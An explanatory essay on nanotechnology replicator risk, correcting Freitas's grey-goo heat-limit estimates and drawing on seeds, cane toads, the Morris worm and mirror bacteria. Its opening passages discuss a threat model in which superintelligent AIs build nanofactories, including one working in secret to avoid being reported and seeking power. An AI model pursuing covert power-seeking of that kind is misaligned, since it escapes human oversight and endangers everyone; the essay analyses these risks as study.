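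Protein science offers a better test of what AI can do. An older scenario of Yudkowsky's, which a LessWrong reader quotes in reply to titotal, began with a superintelligence learning to predict the shapes of proteins. Biologists had worked on that problem for about fifty years when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which is not superintelligent, largely solved it in 2020. This supports Yudkowsky's view that AI can make sudden progress on hard problems in molecular science. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable dataset, and somebody would have to do the experiments to create one.

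The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told titotal that the rate of human research was irrelevant, because the question was whether a million superintelligences could develop a powerful nanofactory within a few years. He put the chance at roughly 50%, but only 5% for one made of diamond-like material. titotal thought the superintelligences could not do it. Both called their numbers guesses. Both were more than 90% confident that some artificial replicator more impressive than bacteria was possible in principle, so they disagreed mainly about time and resources.

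Kokotajlo imagined the AIs working openly, with a nation carrying out their instructions, and thought they might build an automated laboratory in less than a year or in a couple of years. By contrast, titotal considered an AI that had to work in secret. If it employed people, the work would go at a human pace and somebody might report it. To replace them, it would first need people to build the automated laboratory.

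Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly stopped saying "diamondoid" and now spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the old word made people think of the difficulties with diamond. The new phrase avoids those difficulties but is less definite, since every living thing contains covalent bonds. Another reader, Muireall, explained that stiffness would let Drexler's machines work with atomic precision. A design using a material without that stiffness would come to resemble biology, with molecules drifting into place, steps that sometimes fail, and a need for constant repair.

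If AI did compress decades of this research into a few years, governments would have little time to ban free-living replicators or prepare defences. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that such a pace would leave no time for "slow trial and error". Ben Snodin, who collects material on the risks of nanotechnology, expected the technology to arrive relatively late among the inventions of an AI-accelerated world because it is so difficult, though perhaps still soon in calendar time.

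If nanotechnology arrived late, it would be less useful to an AI seeking power. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the AIs control a whole nation's laboratories and workforce before they begin work on nanotechnology, so they already have much of the power it was supposed to bring. But an output maximiser in that position could run experiments for decades, because it would lose so little by waiting.

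## How fast replicators could spread and whether they could be stopped

If a person or an AI built a free-living replicator, the outcome would depend on whether people could stop the machines before they spread too far. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) estimated how much time people would have. He started with machines that multiply unhindered, then added limits one at a time. He reached the reassuring conclusion that fast machines would be detectable by their heat and cooler ones would need many months. Part of this reassurance comes from a mistake in the energy calculation, and much of the rest depends on how efficient the machines are.

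### Growth without limits

The simplest machine that Freitas thought could feed itself outdoors has two of Drexler's molecular arms and a small computer. It contains about 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. He assumed that it could copy itself in about 100 seconds, a tenth of the time Drexler had allowed in 1986 for a larger machine. It would feed on the Earth's living things, whose total mass he put at 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. About 23% of that mass is carbon. Since the machines would also consist largely of carbon, he estimated that there would be enough to make about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of them.

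If each new part starts work as soon as it is ready, the total mass grows continuously:

M = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

Here M₀ is the mass of the first machine, and τ is the time constant, the time in which the machines would build their own mass if they kept working at their present rate. Solving for the time gives

t = τ × ln(M/M₀) = τ × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 76τ

At 100 seconds per time constant, that is 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. If the machines instead do nothing until they are complete, the population doubles every 100 seconds and needs 109 doublings, which take about three hours.

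Because of the logarithm, errors in the masses hardly matter. Starting with a machine a thousand times as heavy would save only seven time constants. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* uses a newer figure of 550 billion tonnes for the carbon in living things, half of Freitas's figure, which shortens the two hours by about 70 seconds. The copying time matters much more. A machine that took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, about as long as the fastest bacteria take, would need 21 hours, and one that took a day would need two and a half months.

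### Wind and scarce elements

A population cannot eat what it cannot reach. Machines this small could not fly much faster than the wind, which Freitas took to average about 10 metres a second. The farthest point on Earth from any starting place is 20,000 km away, so the journey takes at least

20,000,000 m ÷ 10 m/s = 2,000,000 seconds

or about 23 days. If growth began in many places at once, each group would have less far to go, and Freitas concluded that the wind alone could not rule out a conversion within hours. The limit is therefore most useful for a laboratory accident, which starts in one place. Nearly all biomass is on land, so machines from a single accident would also have to cross oceans where they would find little to eat.

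The machines also need the right elements. Freitas compared three published designs for nanoscale parts with the composition of the human body, which he used to represent living matter. Sulphur was the scarcest element relative to need. The designs contain 3.65% to 7.98% sulphur by weight, while the body contains 0.197% and the Earth's crust even less. A machine would have to process 19 to 41 times its own weight of living matter to collect enough sulphur. If copying slowed in proportion, the two hours could stretch to three and a half days. Freitas expected that careful designers could avoid much of this delay by choosing other materials.

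He treated the sulphur shortage only as a delay, but it would also limit the final number of machines. Living matter contains enough sulphur for machines weighing between 2.5% and 5.4% as much as the biomass, not 23%. To multiply beyond that, machines of these designs would have to extract sulphur from soil and rock.

### The heat limit

Ordinary rock offers very little usable energy, so machines of this kind would burn living matter as fuel as well as taking carbon from it. Freitas estimated that a square metre of land carries about 10 kg of biomass holding 100 million joules, ten times as much energy as strong sunlight brings in an eight-hour day. Burning all the biomass would use only about 0.5% of the oxygen in the air, so oxygen would not run out. But diamond holds more chemical energy than the plant matter it would come from, so the machines would have to burn some of the biomass to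 convert the rest, and part of the carbon would end up in the air as carbon dioxide.

Burning fuel produces heat, and Freitas considered this a tighter limit than any of the others. The Earth's temperature is steady when the planet radiates as much energy as it receives. A warm surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature (the Stefan–Boltzmann law), so

P(machines) + P(sun) = 4πR² × e × σ × T⁴

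*R* is the Earth's radius, and 4πR² its surface area. *T* is the average surface temperature in kelvin, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴. The emissivity *e* measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, and Freitas set it at 0.97. He took the heat from the sun as 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. Putting in the numbers and rearranging gives the heat that the machines can release at a given temperature:

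P(machines) = 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts

The result is zero at about 281 K (8°C), the temperature of this simplified Earth without machines. A warming of 4°C, to 285 K, allows the machines 1.0 × 10¹⁶ watts. This is about 500 times the heat that human energy use releases today, based on figures in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024). An average temperature of 300 K (27°C) allows 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts.

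Replicators double at a constant pace until they reach the heat limit. After that, they can add only a fixed mass each second, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. At 300 K, machines that copy themselves in 100 seconds and release 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat for every kilogram they build would reach the limit in less than two hours, when they weigh about 5 × 10¹⁰ kg, or 0.001% of the biomass. Converting the rest would take weeks or months, and faster copying would shorten the total by less than two hours.

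The figure of 100 MJ per kilogram is Drexler's estimate for machinery whose designers did not make efficiency a priority. Freitas multiplied it by the biomass to find the heat released in the last doubling:

100,000,000 J/kg × 5 × 10¹⁵ kg = 5 × 10²³ J

At 285 K, dividing by 1.0 × 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months, which is his headline figure. At 300 K, the last doubling takes a little under four months. Each doubling in the heat-limited period takes twice as long as the one before. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, the whole period lasts about twice as long as the last doubling, or about seven months.

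### A mistake in the energy term

The 100 MJ applies to each kilogram of finished machinery, but Freitas multiplied it by the mass of everything the machines eat. By his own estimate, the finished machines would weigh only 23% as much. Building all of them would release

100,000,000 J/kg × 1.15 × 10¹⁵ kg = 1.15 × 10²³ J

Freitas also calculated in the same paper that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, which confirms the problem, because machines that live on biomass cannot release five times the energy it contains. Even the corrected total is slightly too high, so machines this wasteful would run out of fuel before they finished.

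There is also an inconsistency in how he counted doublings. The 20 months covers only the last doubling, while the seven months covers the whole heat-limited period. In both cases he assigned the full output to the last doubling, although a population builds only half of its final mass then. Dividing the total heat by the permitted rate avoids these difficulties:

- With 4°C of warming: 1.15 × 10²³ ÷ 1.0 × 10¹⁶ = 1.15 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 4.4 months instead of 20.
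- At an average of 300 K: 1.15 × 10²³ ÷ 5.2 × 10¹⁶ = 2.2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 26 days instead of seven months.

Correcting only the mass in Freitas's calculation gives times of 4.6 months and seven weeks. The newer estimate of the carbon in living things would halve all these times. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) cites Freitas for a conversion time as short as a few weeks, which is closer to the corrected figures than to his headline figure.

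A better climate model makes less difference. Balbi and Lingam's version of the same balance accounts for reflected sunlight and the heat the atmosphere traps. By their formula, a warming of 4°C from today's average of about 288 K corresponds to roughly 7 × 10¹⁵ watts, which lengthens the 4.4 months to a little over six.

They also show that solar-powered activity adds much less heat than burning fuel, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Drexler's artificial "plants" could therefore crowd out real ones without coming near the heat limit. The limit applies to his omnivorous "bacteria", which get their energy by consuming living matter.

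Another weakness of the balance equation is that it assumes the planet's temperature has had time to settle. Freitas noted that 10²³ joules spread evenly through the oceans and land would warm them by only about 0.01°C, so a fast enough conversion could finish before the climate warmed much. But he argued that the heat would not spread evenly. If it were released into the machines and the plants they were eating, it would be enough to heat them by about 5,000°C. To avoid igniting the plants, the machines would have to work slowly enough for the surrounding air to carry the heat away. This local limit is more convincing than the global one, but it is harder to calculate because it depends on wind and on the thickness of the still air around a leaf. Freitas gave only crude estimates and left the details to others.

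### Machines that live on air, seabed or rock

Freitas also considered machines that would first multiply on something other than living matter. Airborne machines would take carbon from carbon dioxide and energy from sunlight, and their growth would stop accelerating once they blocked most of the light, after about two days in his example. Machines on the seabed could draw on methane deposits and dissolved carbon dioxide, which hold more than ten times as much carbon as living things do. Energy would limit them, because methane and carbon dioxide release very little when they react, and oxygen would have to come down from the surface. Machines on bare rock could use its plentiful silicon, aluminium and iron, but sunlight would again limit their growth. Even if they covered all the land, they would need about 2.6 years to equal the weight of the biomass.

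The airborne estimate assumes that ultraviolet light disables a machine by breaking a single chemical bond, so each machine needs a thick shield. Yudkowsky objected that this assumption is cautious when trying to prove that nanomachines can work, but not when trying to show how slowly dangerous ones would spread. He argued that any practical design would have to tolerate some damage, so the calculation should allow for a thousand or more broken bonds.

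### Freitas's case for early warning

Machines could avoid producing detectable heat by growing slowly, but they would still have to consume biomass faster than plants replaced it. Freitas estimated that this would mean removing between 0.4% and 10% of the biomass each year. Machines near this minimum rate would need years or decades to consume it all, and people could find them by examining samples of soil, water and air.

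He therefore recommended continuous infrared satellite surveillance of the Earth's surface to look for unexplained hot spots, with direct sampling as the technology developed. He also called for a long-term research programme on defences and an immediate international moratorium on building free-living replicators, though computer simulations could continue.

The defences would also be nanomachines. In the most ambitious version, about 10²¹ of them would together inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell roughly once a year. Their combined volume would be only about 1,000 cubic metres. Freitas thought defenders would have the advantage because people could build them in advance, because they would not need to copy themselves, and because it is easier to break a complicated machine than to build one.

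He also gave a condition for holding an outbreak steady. If a defender needs time *d* to find and disable one replicator, and a replicator needs time τ to make a copy, then

defenders needed ≥ (d/τ) × replicators

Freitas expected *d* to be much shorter than τ. With a copying time of 100 seconds, defenders that took ten seconds per replicator could hold ten times their own number in check. If they took an hour, 36 defenders would be needed for every replicator. Finding a replicator may take much longer than breaking it, and a patrol that visits each cell once a year is extremely slow compared with a copying time of 100 seconds. The plan therefore relies on a few early discoveries bringing in many more defenders.

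### Finney's reply

Hal Finney, an American software developer, replied to Freitas within weeks on a mailing list for people interested in future technology. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had too few. He accepted most of the quantitative analysis but not the conclusion that the problem was manageable.

Finney first objected to the 20-month figure, which assumes that the machines grow slowly enough to warm the world by no more than 4°C and so escape notice. But people would notice living things disappearing long before they could detect a change in the global average temperature. Finney's example was that people would notice the loss of New York even if the world had warmed by only four degrees. If the machines cannot stay hidden, growing slowly gives them no advantage, and machines without any strategy would not limit their heat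 anyway.

Robert Bradbury, who had prepared the web version of Freitas's paper, conceded this the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He said the paper was meant to set general limits, and that growth rates in different environments would have needed much more complicated equations. When he first read the draft, he thought 20 months was far too fast and everyone was doomed, but he became more optimistic when he considered what defenders could do in that time.

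Finney then questioned the assumed efficiency. Drexler's figure of 100 MJ per kilogram is for systems not designed for low waste, but low waste would be one of the main design goals for machines trying to escape notice by staying cool. At 10 MJ per kilogram, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Drexler thought 0.1 MJ per kilogram might be possible in theory, and heat would then hardly slow the machines. Freitas had argued that early designs would be wasteful, but Finney pointed out that the paper did not limit its result to early designs.

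Bradbury replied that efficient machines would be slow because fast chemistry wastes energy. He knew of no evidence that a system could be both fast and efficient, and he doubted that anyone knew how to reach Drexler's theoretical figure.

Even a correct estimate of the warning time would not show that people could stop the replicators in that time. Finney complained that the paper treated detection as the hard part and defence as relatively easy, when most people who had discussed the subject thought the opposite. They thought the attacker had the easier task, because it can destroy anything while the defenders have to preserve the living world. Freitas instead described replicators struggling to survive and defenders free to destroy them.

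Finney's last technical objection was that the paper set primitive replicators against much more advanced defenders. Its replicators waste more energy than living things do, while its defenders can enter every cell on the planet, recognise an intruder and remove it without harming the host. He thought such defenders would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that grey goo could wipe out the world ten times over before anyone built them. He also suspected that the Foresight Institute had made a political decision to play down the danger. Bradbury doubted this, but Yudkowsky agreed with Finney.

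Bradbury answered that the defence would begin with simple monitoring of heat and gases, using existing instruments, and become more complex as nanotechnology improved. He later explained that he saw satellites mainly as a way to detect accidents, which start at a single point. He thought a satellite that viewed each place every few hours or days would detect an outbreak in time. But a wind of 10 metres a second could carry the machines about 860 km in a day, so an outbreak might reach several countries before a satellite that passed once a day detected it.

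### Heat as an alarm, and killing without converting

In a second message, Finney considered what would happen if the machines were already widespread and did not limit their heat. He calculated that reaching boiling temperatures would take about 70 times the heat output that causes 4°C of warming. A population can grow by that factor in six or seven doublings, or about ten minutes, so global warming would be useless as an alarm. Freitas's formula gives a factor of about 37, which takes just over five doublings.

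The machines' heat output could rise this quickly, but the temperature would lag behind. By Freitas's figures, it takes about 5 × 10²¹ joules to warm the whole atmosphere by 1°C. All the energy in the biosphere would therefore warm it by only about 20°C, so machines burning living matter could scorch the land but could not boil the planet. This delay also makes the global average temperature even less useful as a warning than Finney thought. At the heat output that corresponds to 4°C of warming, the air would take about six days to warm by the first degree. Local hot spots would appear much sooner, so it makes sense to look for them.

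Peter McCluskey, another participant in the discussion, pointed out in a message of 19 May 2000 that the heat limit applies to converting living matter into machines, and that killing it may take much less energy. If the machines converted only a tenth of the living matter they reached and left the rest in pieces, they might spread ten times as fast. It would make little difference to people whether a forest had been converted or only destroyed. He thought the calculation should start from the minimum energy needed to disable living things, which nobody had estimated.

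McCluskey was also unconvinced by the emphasis on detection. He gave AIDS, wildfires and military invasions as examples of threats that can do great damage even when people notice them early. Four years later, Freitas and Merkle used fire to argue the opposite. Societies deal with fires in stages, from a kitchen extinguisher to fleets of aircraft, and they expected the response to nanotechnology accidents to be equally effective. But fire brigades had centuries of experience with small fires, while the first people to fight a free-living replicator might have no chance to practice.

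### How much depends on efficiency

The corrected times are proportional to the heat the machines release per kilogram they build. The table shows how long the heat limit alone would delay the machines.

| Heat per kilogram built | Basis for the figure | With 4°C of warming | At an average of 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | Freitas's assumption | 4.4 months | 26 days |
| 20 MJ | Typical of microbes | 27 days | 5 days |
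| 10 MJ | Finney's example | 13 days | 2.6 days |
| 5 MJ | *E. coli* on rich food | 7 days | 1.3 days |
| 0.1 MJ | Drexler's theoretical figure | 3 hours | 37 minutes |

In the bottom row, the minimum time set by heat at 300 K is shorter than the two hours unlimited growth would take, so heat is no longer the main obstacle.

Finney's strongest evidence for a lower figure was a comparison with plants. Freitas had written that vegetation dissipates 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon it fixes, but this is probably the energy that plants store, not the energy they dissipate. Glucose holds 16 MJ per kilogram and is 40% carbon, so it stores 40 MJ per kilogram of carbon.

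Measurements of microbes are a better guide. *Thermodynamic dissipation constrains metabolic versatility of unicellular growth* (Cossetto, Rodenfels and Sartori, 2025) compiles 504 growth experiments from eight decades of research. The median energy loss was about 500 kilojoules for each mole of carbon in new cells, or roughly 20 MJ per kilogram of dry matter. This loss did not depend on how fast the cells grew, which counts against Bradbury's claim that efficient growth must be slow.

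The bacterium *E. coli* wastes even less energy on rich food. Based on measurements used in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), a cell that divides every 20 minutes releases only about 5 MJ of heat per kilogram of dry matter. However, these bacteria fed on a broth of sugar and protein fragments and turned it into similar soft material. A machine that made something like diamond out of wood would need much more chemistry, so it might well waste more energy.

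Physics does not settle the question either. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no universal law connects the heat a replicator releases to its rates of growth and decay. England had derived a minimum for this heat that rises with the replicator's growth rate and durability. *E. coli* releases less than three times this minimum. If the minimum applied generally, a tough and fast replicator would have to run hotter than a fragile or slow one. But England's derivation compares copying with its exact reverse, in which a replicator turns back into its ingredients. Real replicators decay into other waste products, so copying and decay are separate processes.

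In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, Freitas suggested that machines might be able to build diamond reliably only at very low temperatures. If so, replicators that depend on building diamond would be much easier to defend against.

Efficiency does not affect the growth calculation or the 23 days that the wind would need to carry machines around the world from one place. Heat also still limits any machine that burns living matter quickly, unless it comes close to Drexler's theoretical figure. But the claim that people would have many months to respond does not hold, because it requires wasteful machines that also keep the planet cool, and even then the corrected time is four to six months. Bradbury expected that people could deploy defences within days or weeks if they had prepared them in advance. That might be soon enough against machines that needed 26 days,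 but probably not against machines that needed three.

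## How producers have treated things that copy themselves

Nobody has yet had to decide whether to sell or release a self-copying nanomachine, but people have made that decision about seeds, animals and computer programs. Their decisions provide a rough test of the claim that manufacturers would have no use for free-living replicators. The claim is fairly accurate for firms that sell the replicators themselves, but inaccurate for people who only want the work the replicators do.

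### Seeds that farmers can copy

A farmer who buys soybeans also acquires the means of making more soybeans. One plant bears dozens of beans, and each of them can grow into another plant. At 30 beans a plant, a farmer who replanted every bean would have

30⁸ ≈ 656 billion

descendants of a single seed after eight generations. The seed company would have sold one bean.

Seed companies have limited this copying in several ways. The oldest is hybrid breeding, which spread through American maize farming from the 1930s. Hybrid seed comes from a cross between two inbred lines. Its offspring are uneven and yield less, so most farmers buy new seed every year even though seed saved from the last crop would grow.

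The American company Monsanto relied on contracts and patents for its soybeans. It sold seed for plants that survive glyphosate, the weedkiller in its Roundup. Its licence let farmers plant the seed in one season and sell the crop, but not save any of the harvest for replanting. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, kept to these terms for his main crop. He wanted cheaper seed for a riskier late-season crop, so he bought ordinary soybeans from a grain elevator, a business that stores and resells harvested crops. He planted them, sprayed the field with glyphosate to kill any plants without the patented trait, and saved seed from the survivors. He harvested eight crops this way before Monsanto sued him, and a court awarded the company $84,456.

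The US Supreme Court upheld the award in *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013). It held that a buyer may use or resell a patented article but may not make new ones. Otherwise, Justice Elena Kagan wrote, the patent monopoly would last "for only one transaction" instead of 20 years. Bowman had also argued that because soybeans sprout naturally, the beans had made the copies, not him. Kagan rejected what she called the "blame-the-bean defense" because Bowman had chosen, planted, sprayed and harvested the beans himself.

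The Court limited its ruling to cases like Bowman's and left open what would happen if a product copied itself outside the buyer's control, as a free-living replicator would. A manufacturer might win that argument and still gain little because, unlike in Bowman's case, it would have no one to collect damages from if unlicensed copies spread through a forest. Manufacturers that sell replicators therefore have a commercial reason to make them dependent, in addition to the engineering reasons that Phoenix and Drexler gave.

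Seed companies could also use genetic design to prevent copying. In March 1998, the US Department of Agriculture and the cotton-seed company Delta & Pine Land received a patent on a method for making plants whose seeds would not germinate. Critics named it "Terminator". Monsanto had agreed to merge with Delta & Pine Land and was about to acquire the method. But in his *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro* (1999), dated 4 October and addressed to the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, Shapiro promised not to commercialise sterile seeds.

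Monsanto gave up little by making this promise. It didn't yet own any sterile-seed technology, and Shapiro described the technology's usefulness as speculative and any product as at least five years away. In *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle* (2001), Gerald Graham attributed the decision to widespread public pressure while the company's image and share price were suffering, and above all to a rebuke from the head of the Rockefeller Foundation. Shapiro also left open the possibility of a system that would switch off the valuable trait in saved seed but leave the seed fertile. This would protect Monsanto's revenue just as well but wouldn't stop the plant from spreading.

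Sterile seed would have worked much like the safeguards in the Foresight Guidelines, since a plant that cannot reproduce cannot spread. The opposition came largely from people concerned about farmers in poor countries, who save seed because they cannot afford to buy it every year. Customers may therefore resist a design that is both safe and profitable for the seller, because it stops them from saving money by making their own copies.

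Sellers also control only the copying that loses them sales. In 2003, seed and pollen from a glyphosate-resistant lawn grass escaped from trial fields in Oregon, and the grass established itself in the wild. Scotts, which was developing the grass with Monsanto, agreed in 2007 to pay a $500,000 penalty. Both firms had good reason to stop golf courses from growing the grass without a licence, but that incentive did not prevent its escape from the trial fields.

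### Cane toads in Queensland

Queensland's sugar growers wanted toads for pest control, not as a product to sell. The pests were several species of native beetle whose larvae eat the roots of sugar cane. In 1900 the growers' lobbying led the state government to set up the Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations, whose entomologists tried insecticides, soil fumigation, parasitic fungi and physical removal. Some of these methods showed promise but cost too much, and others failed.

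In 1932, a speaker at a sugar technologists' conference in Puerto Rico reported that a large American toad was controlling beetles in cane fields there. Queensland Historical Atlas' *Introducing the cane toad* reports that on the night of 1 June 1935, the entomologist Reginald Mungomery and two colleagues from Hawaii collected 51 female and 51 male toads from lawns in suburban Honolulu. One male died on the voyage, and the other 101 toads went into a pen with a pond at a research station near Gordonvale, in north Queensland. On 19 August, 58 days after the original toads landed, Mungomery and an assistant released 2,400 toads.

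The historian Peter Griggs, whom PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia* quotes, found no evidence that anyone had tested whether the toads would eat the beetles, although the Bureau had tested earlier methods carefully. The Queensland beetles were also different species from those in Puerto Rico and Hawaii. Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned that the toad "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus", and he persuaded the federal health department to ban further releases in December 1935. The Bureau and the growers then lobbied the state government, which lobbied the prime minister. He lifted the ban in September 1936, and the Bureau released thousands more toads that month.

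According to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*, the toads had no appreciable effect on the beetles, which growers now control with chemicals. CNN's *This warty toxic pest threatens entire ecosystems* puts the current toad population at about 200 million. *Choose your meals carefully*, a study of how native lizards respond to the toads, reports that the toads have occupied more than 1.2 million square kilometres, about five times the area of the United Kingdom.

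The toads' growth also departed far from simple doubling. In the pen, 101 toads became 2,400 in 58 days, doubling about every 13 days. Growing from 2,400 to 200 million took a little over 16 doublings and about 90 years, or five and a half years per doubling on average. Outdoors, most of the young die, and only the toads at the edge of the range find unoccupied land. The front moves west at 40 to 60 km a year, whereas Freitas assumed that the wind would carry nanomachines about 860 km in a day.

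The toads' slow spread gave Australia plenty of time to respond, but its government was unwilling to disappoint the sugar industry. Froggatt gave his warning within months, when the toads still occupied a small part of one state. The authorities had the power to act on it, but they used that power for only nine months. Defenders can therefore fail even with plenty of time, which most discussions of grey goo treat as the scarce resource.

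Most of the harm fell on predators, which often die after eating the toads because the toads are poisonous at every stage of life. Populations of the yellow-spotted monitor, a large lizard, fell by more than 90%. In *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021) surveyed 45 sites and found no sign of recovery at most of the sites the toads had reached, some up to 80 years earlier. The related lace monitor, which lives in the east, was largely unaffected. The toads have caused severe local losses but have not taken over the whole ecosystem.

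The cost is still growing as the toads head for the Pilbara, a mining region on the other side of the continent from Gordonvale. Curtin University researchers predict that the toads could colonise up to three quarters of the region within three decades and put 25 native species at risk of serious decline (Thomas, 2025, *New study reveals devastating impact of cane toads approaching the Pilbara*). The researchers want to stop them in a dry coastal strip, where the only water comes from cattle watering points, by replacing open dams with tanks that toads can't enter. If the toads got through, removing them from the Pilbara would be virtually impossible and would cost billions of dollars, according to Charles Darwin University's *Eradication would cost billions*. The mining company BHP helped to pay for the research, although the sugar industry created the problem.

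The industry deliberately released a free-living replicator to protect its output, and fought to release more after a competent scientist had objected. The argument from efficiency fails here for two reasons. The growers did not sell toads, so every free copy benefited them. They also paid nothing for the features that would make a free-living nanomachine so expensive to design, because evolution had already produced an animal that could find its own food and reproduce outdoors.

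The second reason limits the comparison, since the growers could collect toads that already existed, and no such nanomachine exists yet. But the cost of designing one falls mainly on whoever builds the first. If a laboratory or an army had already done so, a later user with a large outdoor problem, such as an oil spill or a weed, would be in much the same position as the growers. Phoenix and Drexler asked whether a manufacturer would pay for the engineering. The toad case is a reason to ask also who would use the machine if it were already available.

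The growers had reason to be hopeful. In the 1920s, Australian scientists had released an Argentine moth whose caterpillars eat prickly pear, a cactus that had overrun huge areas of farmland. Within about a decade, the moth had cleared most of the cactus. According to the National Museum, Griggs speculated that this success encouraged the Bureau to try the toad. The moth was also a free-living replicator, but scientists had tested its diet before releasing it, and it depended on cactus, so its numbers fell when the cactus ran short. Toads eat almost anything they can swallow, so a shortage of beetles does not limit their numbers.

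Companies that sell pest control prefer organisms whose modified genes die out. The British firm Oxitec sells mosquitoes with a gene that kills their female offspring before adulthood. The gene disappears after a few generations, so a customer who wants lasting control has to buy more. A gene drive, by contrast, would spread a trait through a wild population without further releases. Charities and governments have paid for most of the research on gene drives. This fits the economic argument, because a customer would need to buy a successful gene drive only once.

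### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, also had nothing to sell when he released a program on 2 November 1988 that copied itself from computer to computer over the early internet. According to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), it reached many sites within an hour and reportedly infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, on a network of just over 60,000. The infected machines slowed or stopped because they were running too many copies at once.

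PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony* explains the mistake that let copies of the worm pile up. A worm can avoid this by checking whether a machine already has a copy and leaving if it does. Morris expected administrators to protect their machines by faking that result, so he programmed the worm to ignore it one time in seven.

A little arithmetic shows why this was far too often. Suppose that each copy makes *a* successful attempts an hour to reach another machine. At first, nearly every attempt finds a clean machine, and the number of copies *C* grows at the rate

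dC/dt = a × C

When every machine has a copy, six attempts in seven come to nothing, and the rate becomes

dC/dt = (a/7) × C

The growth is still exponential, but the doubling time is seven times as long. If the number of copies had doubled every ten minutes at the start (an invented figure), it would now double every 70 minutes, and 12 hours later the average machine would be running more than 1,200 copies, unless it had failed first. If the chance had been one in 7,000 instead of one in seven, the doubling time would have been about seven weeks, but administrators could have blocked the worm almost perfectly by faking the answer. Morris could not stop the worm himself because he had made it hard to stop.

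Morris's lawyer argued at the 1990 trial that his client had not meant the worm to reinfect machines so fast, and Morris apologised in court. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The worm partly fits the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's claim that nobody could make grey goo by accident, because Morris made it able to spread on purpose and only its speed was an accident. But the claim is not very reassuring if a person can build a replicator deliberately, intend it to be harmless, and get one number wrong. PC Gamer says Morris intended to demonstrate flaws in the Unix operating system. He did not want to sell anything, win a war or frighten anyone.

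University experts cleared the worm from most sites in two days, and it apparently did no permanent damage, though GAO warned that a few changes to the program could have made it far more destructive. The defenders had advantages they would lack outdoors, since they could take a machine off the network, study an exact copy of the worm at leisure, and send the same repair to everyone. The worm could also copy itself easily because every computer it reached was already built to run and copy programs.

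A later worm, NotPetya, is some evidence against the argument that armies would avoid weapons that might spread back to them. Russian military hackers released the destructive program in June 2017 to attack Ukraine. It also disabled the Danish shipping company Maersk and hit companies in Russia, and the White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. Its builders either misjudged how far it would spread or did not much care.

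### Mirror bacteria

The nearest thing to a free-living replicator that anyone might build in the coming decades is a mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses only one form of most of them. Its proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars instead.

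A mirror bacterium's chemistry would work as well as an ordinary bacterium's, but other organisms would have trouble dealing with it. Enzymes and immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape, much as a right-hand glove fits only a right hand. Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues warned of the consequences in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024. The paper's 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Two of the authors summarise the analysis in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, writing that mirror bacteria could resist many of the immune mechanisms that protect people, and that scientists could build them within 10 to 30 years.

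Richard Jones's argument that engineers would have to outdo evolution does not apply to a mirror bacterium. They would only need to build a mirror image of an existing bacterium, without improving its design. It might spread because its enemies could not digest or infect it. Froggatt worried about the cane toad for the same reason, calling it "immune from enemies".

A mirror bacterium would not be grey goo in the full sense, because most living matter would have the wrong handedness for it to eat. It would depend on nutrients that have no handedness, or on sunlight if it could photosynthesise, so it might grow slowly. The danger is that it would infect animals and plants that could not fight it off, and that nothing would keep its numbers down in soil and water.

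The commercial interest is in mirror molecules. The body's enzymes break them down slowly, so a mirror-image drug could last longer than an ordinary one. Chemists can already make short mirror proteins in the laboratory without living cells, and a company could sell such drugs without making mirror bacteria. Phoenix and Drexler described this pattern, in which a valuable product can be made without a replicator.

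But chemical synthesis becomes difficult and expensive as proteins get longer. Mirror bacteria growing in a tank could make long proteins cheaply, just as ordinary bacteria make insulin. They would also be immune to the viruses that sometimes ruin a factory's bacterial cultures. A manufacturer might therefore want them for this immunity, which would also make them dangerous if they escaped. The manufacturer would not need them to survive outdoors, but unlike the builder of a nanomachine, it would have to do extra work to remove that ability.

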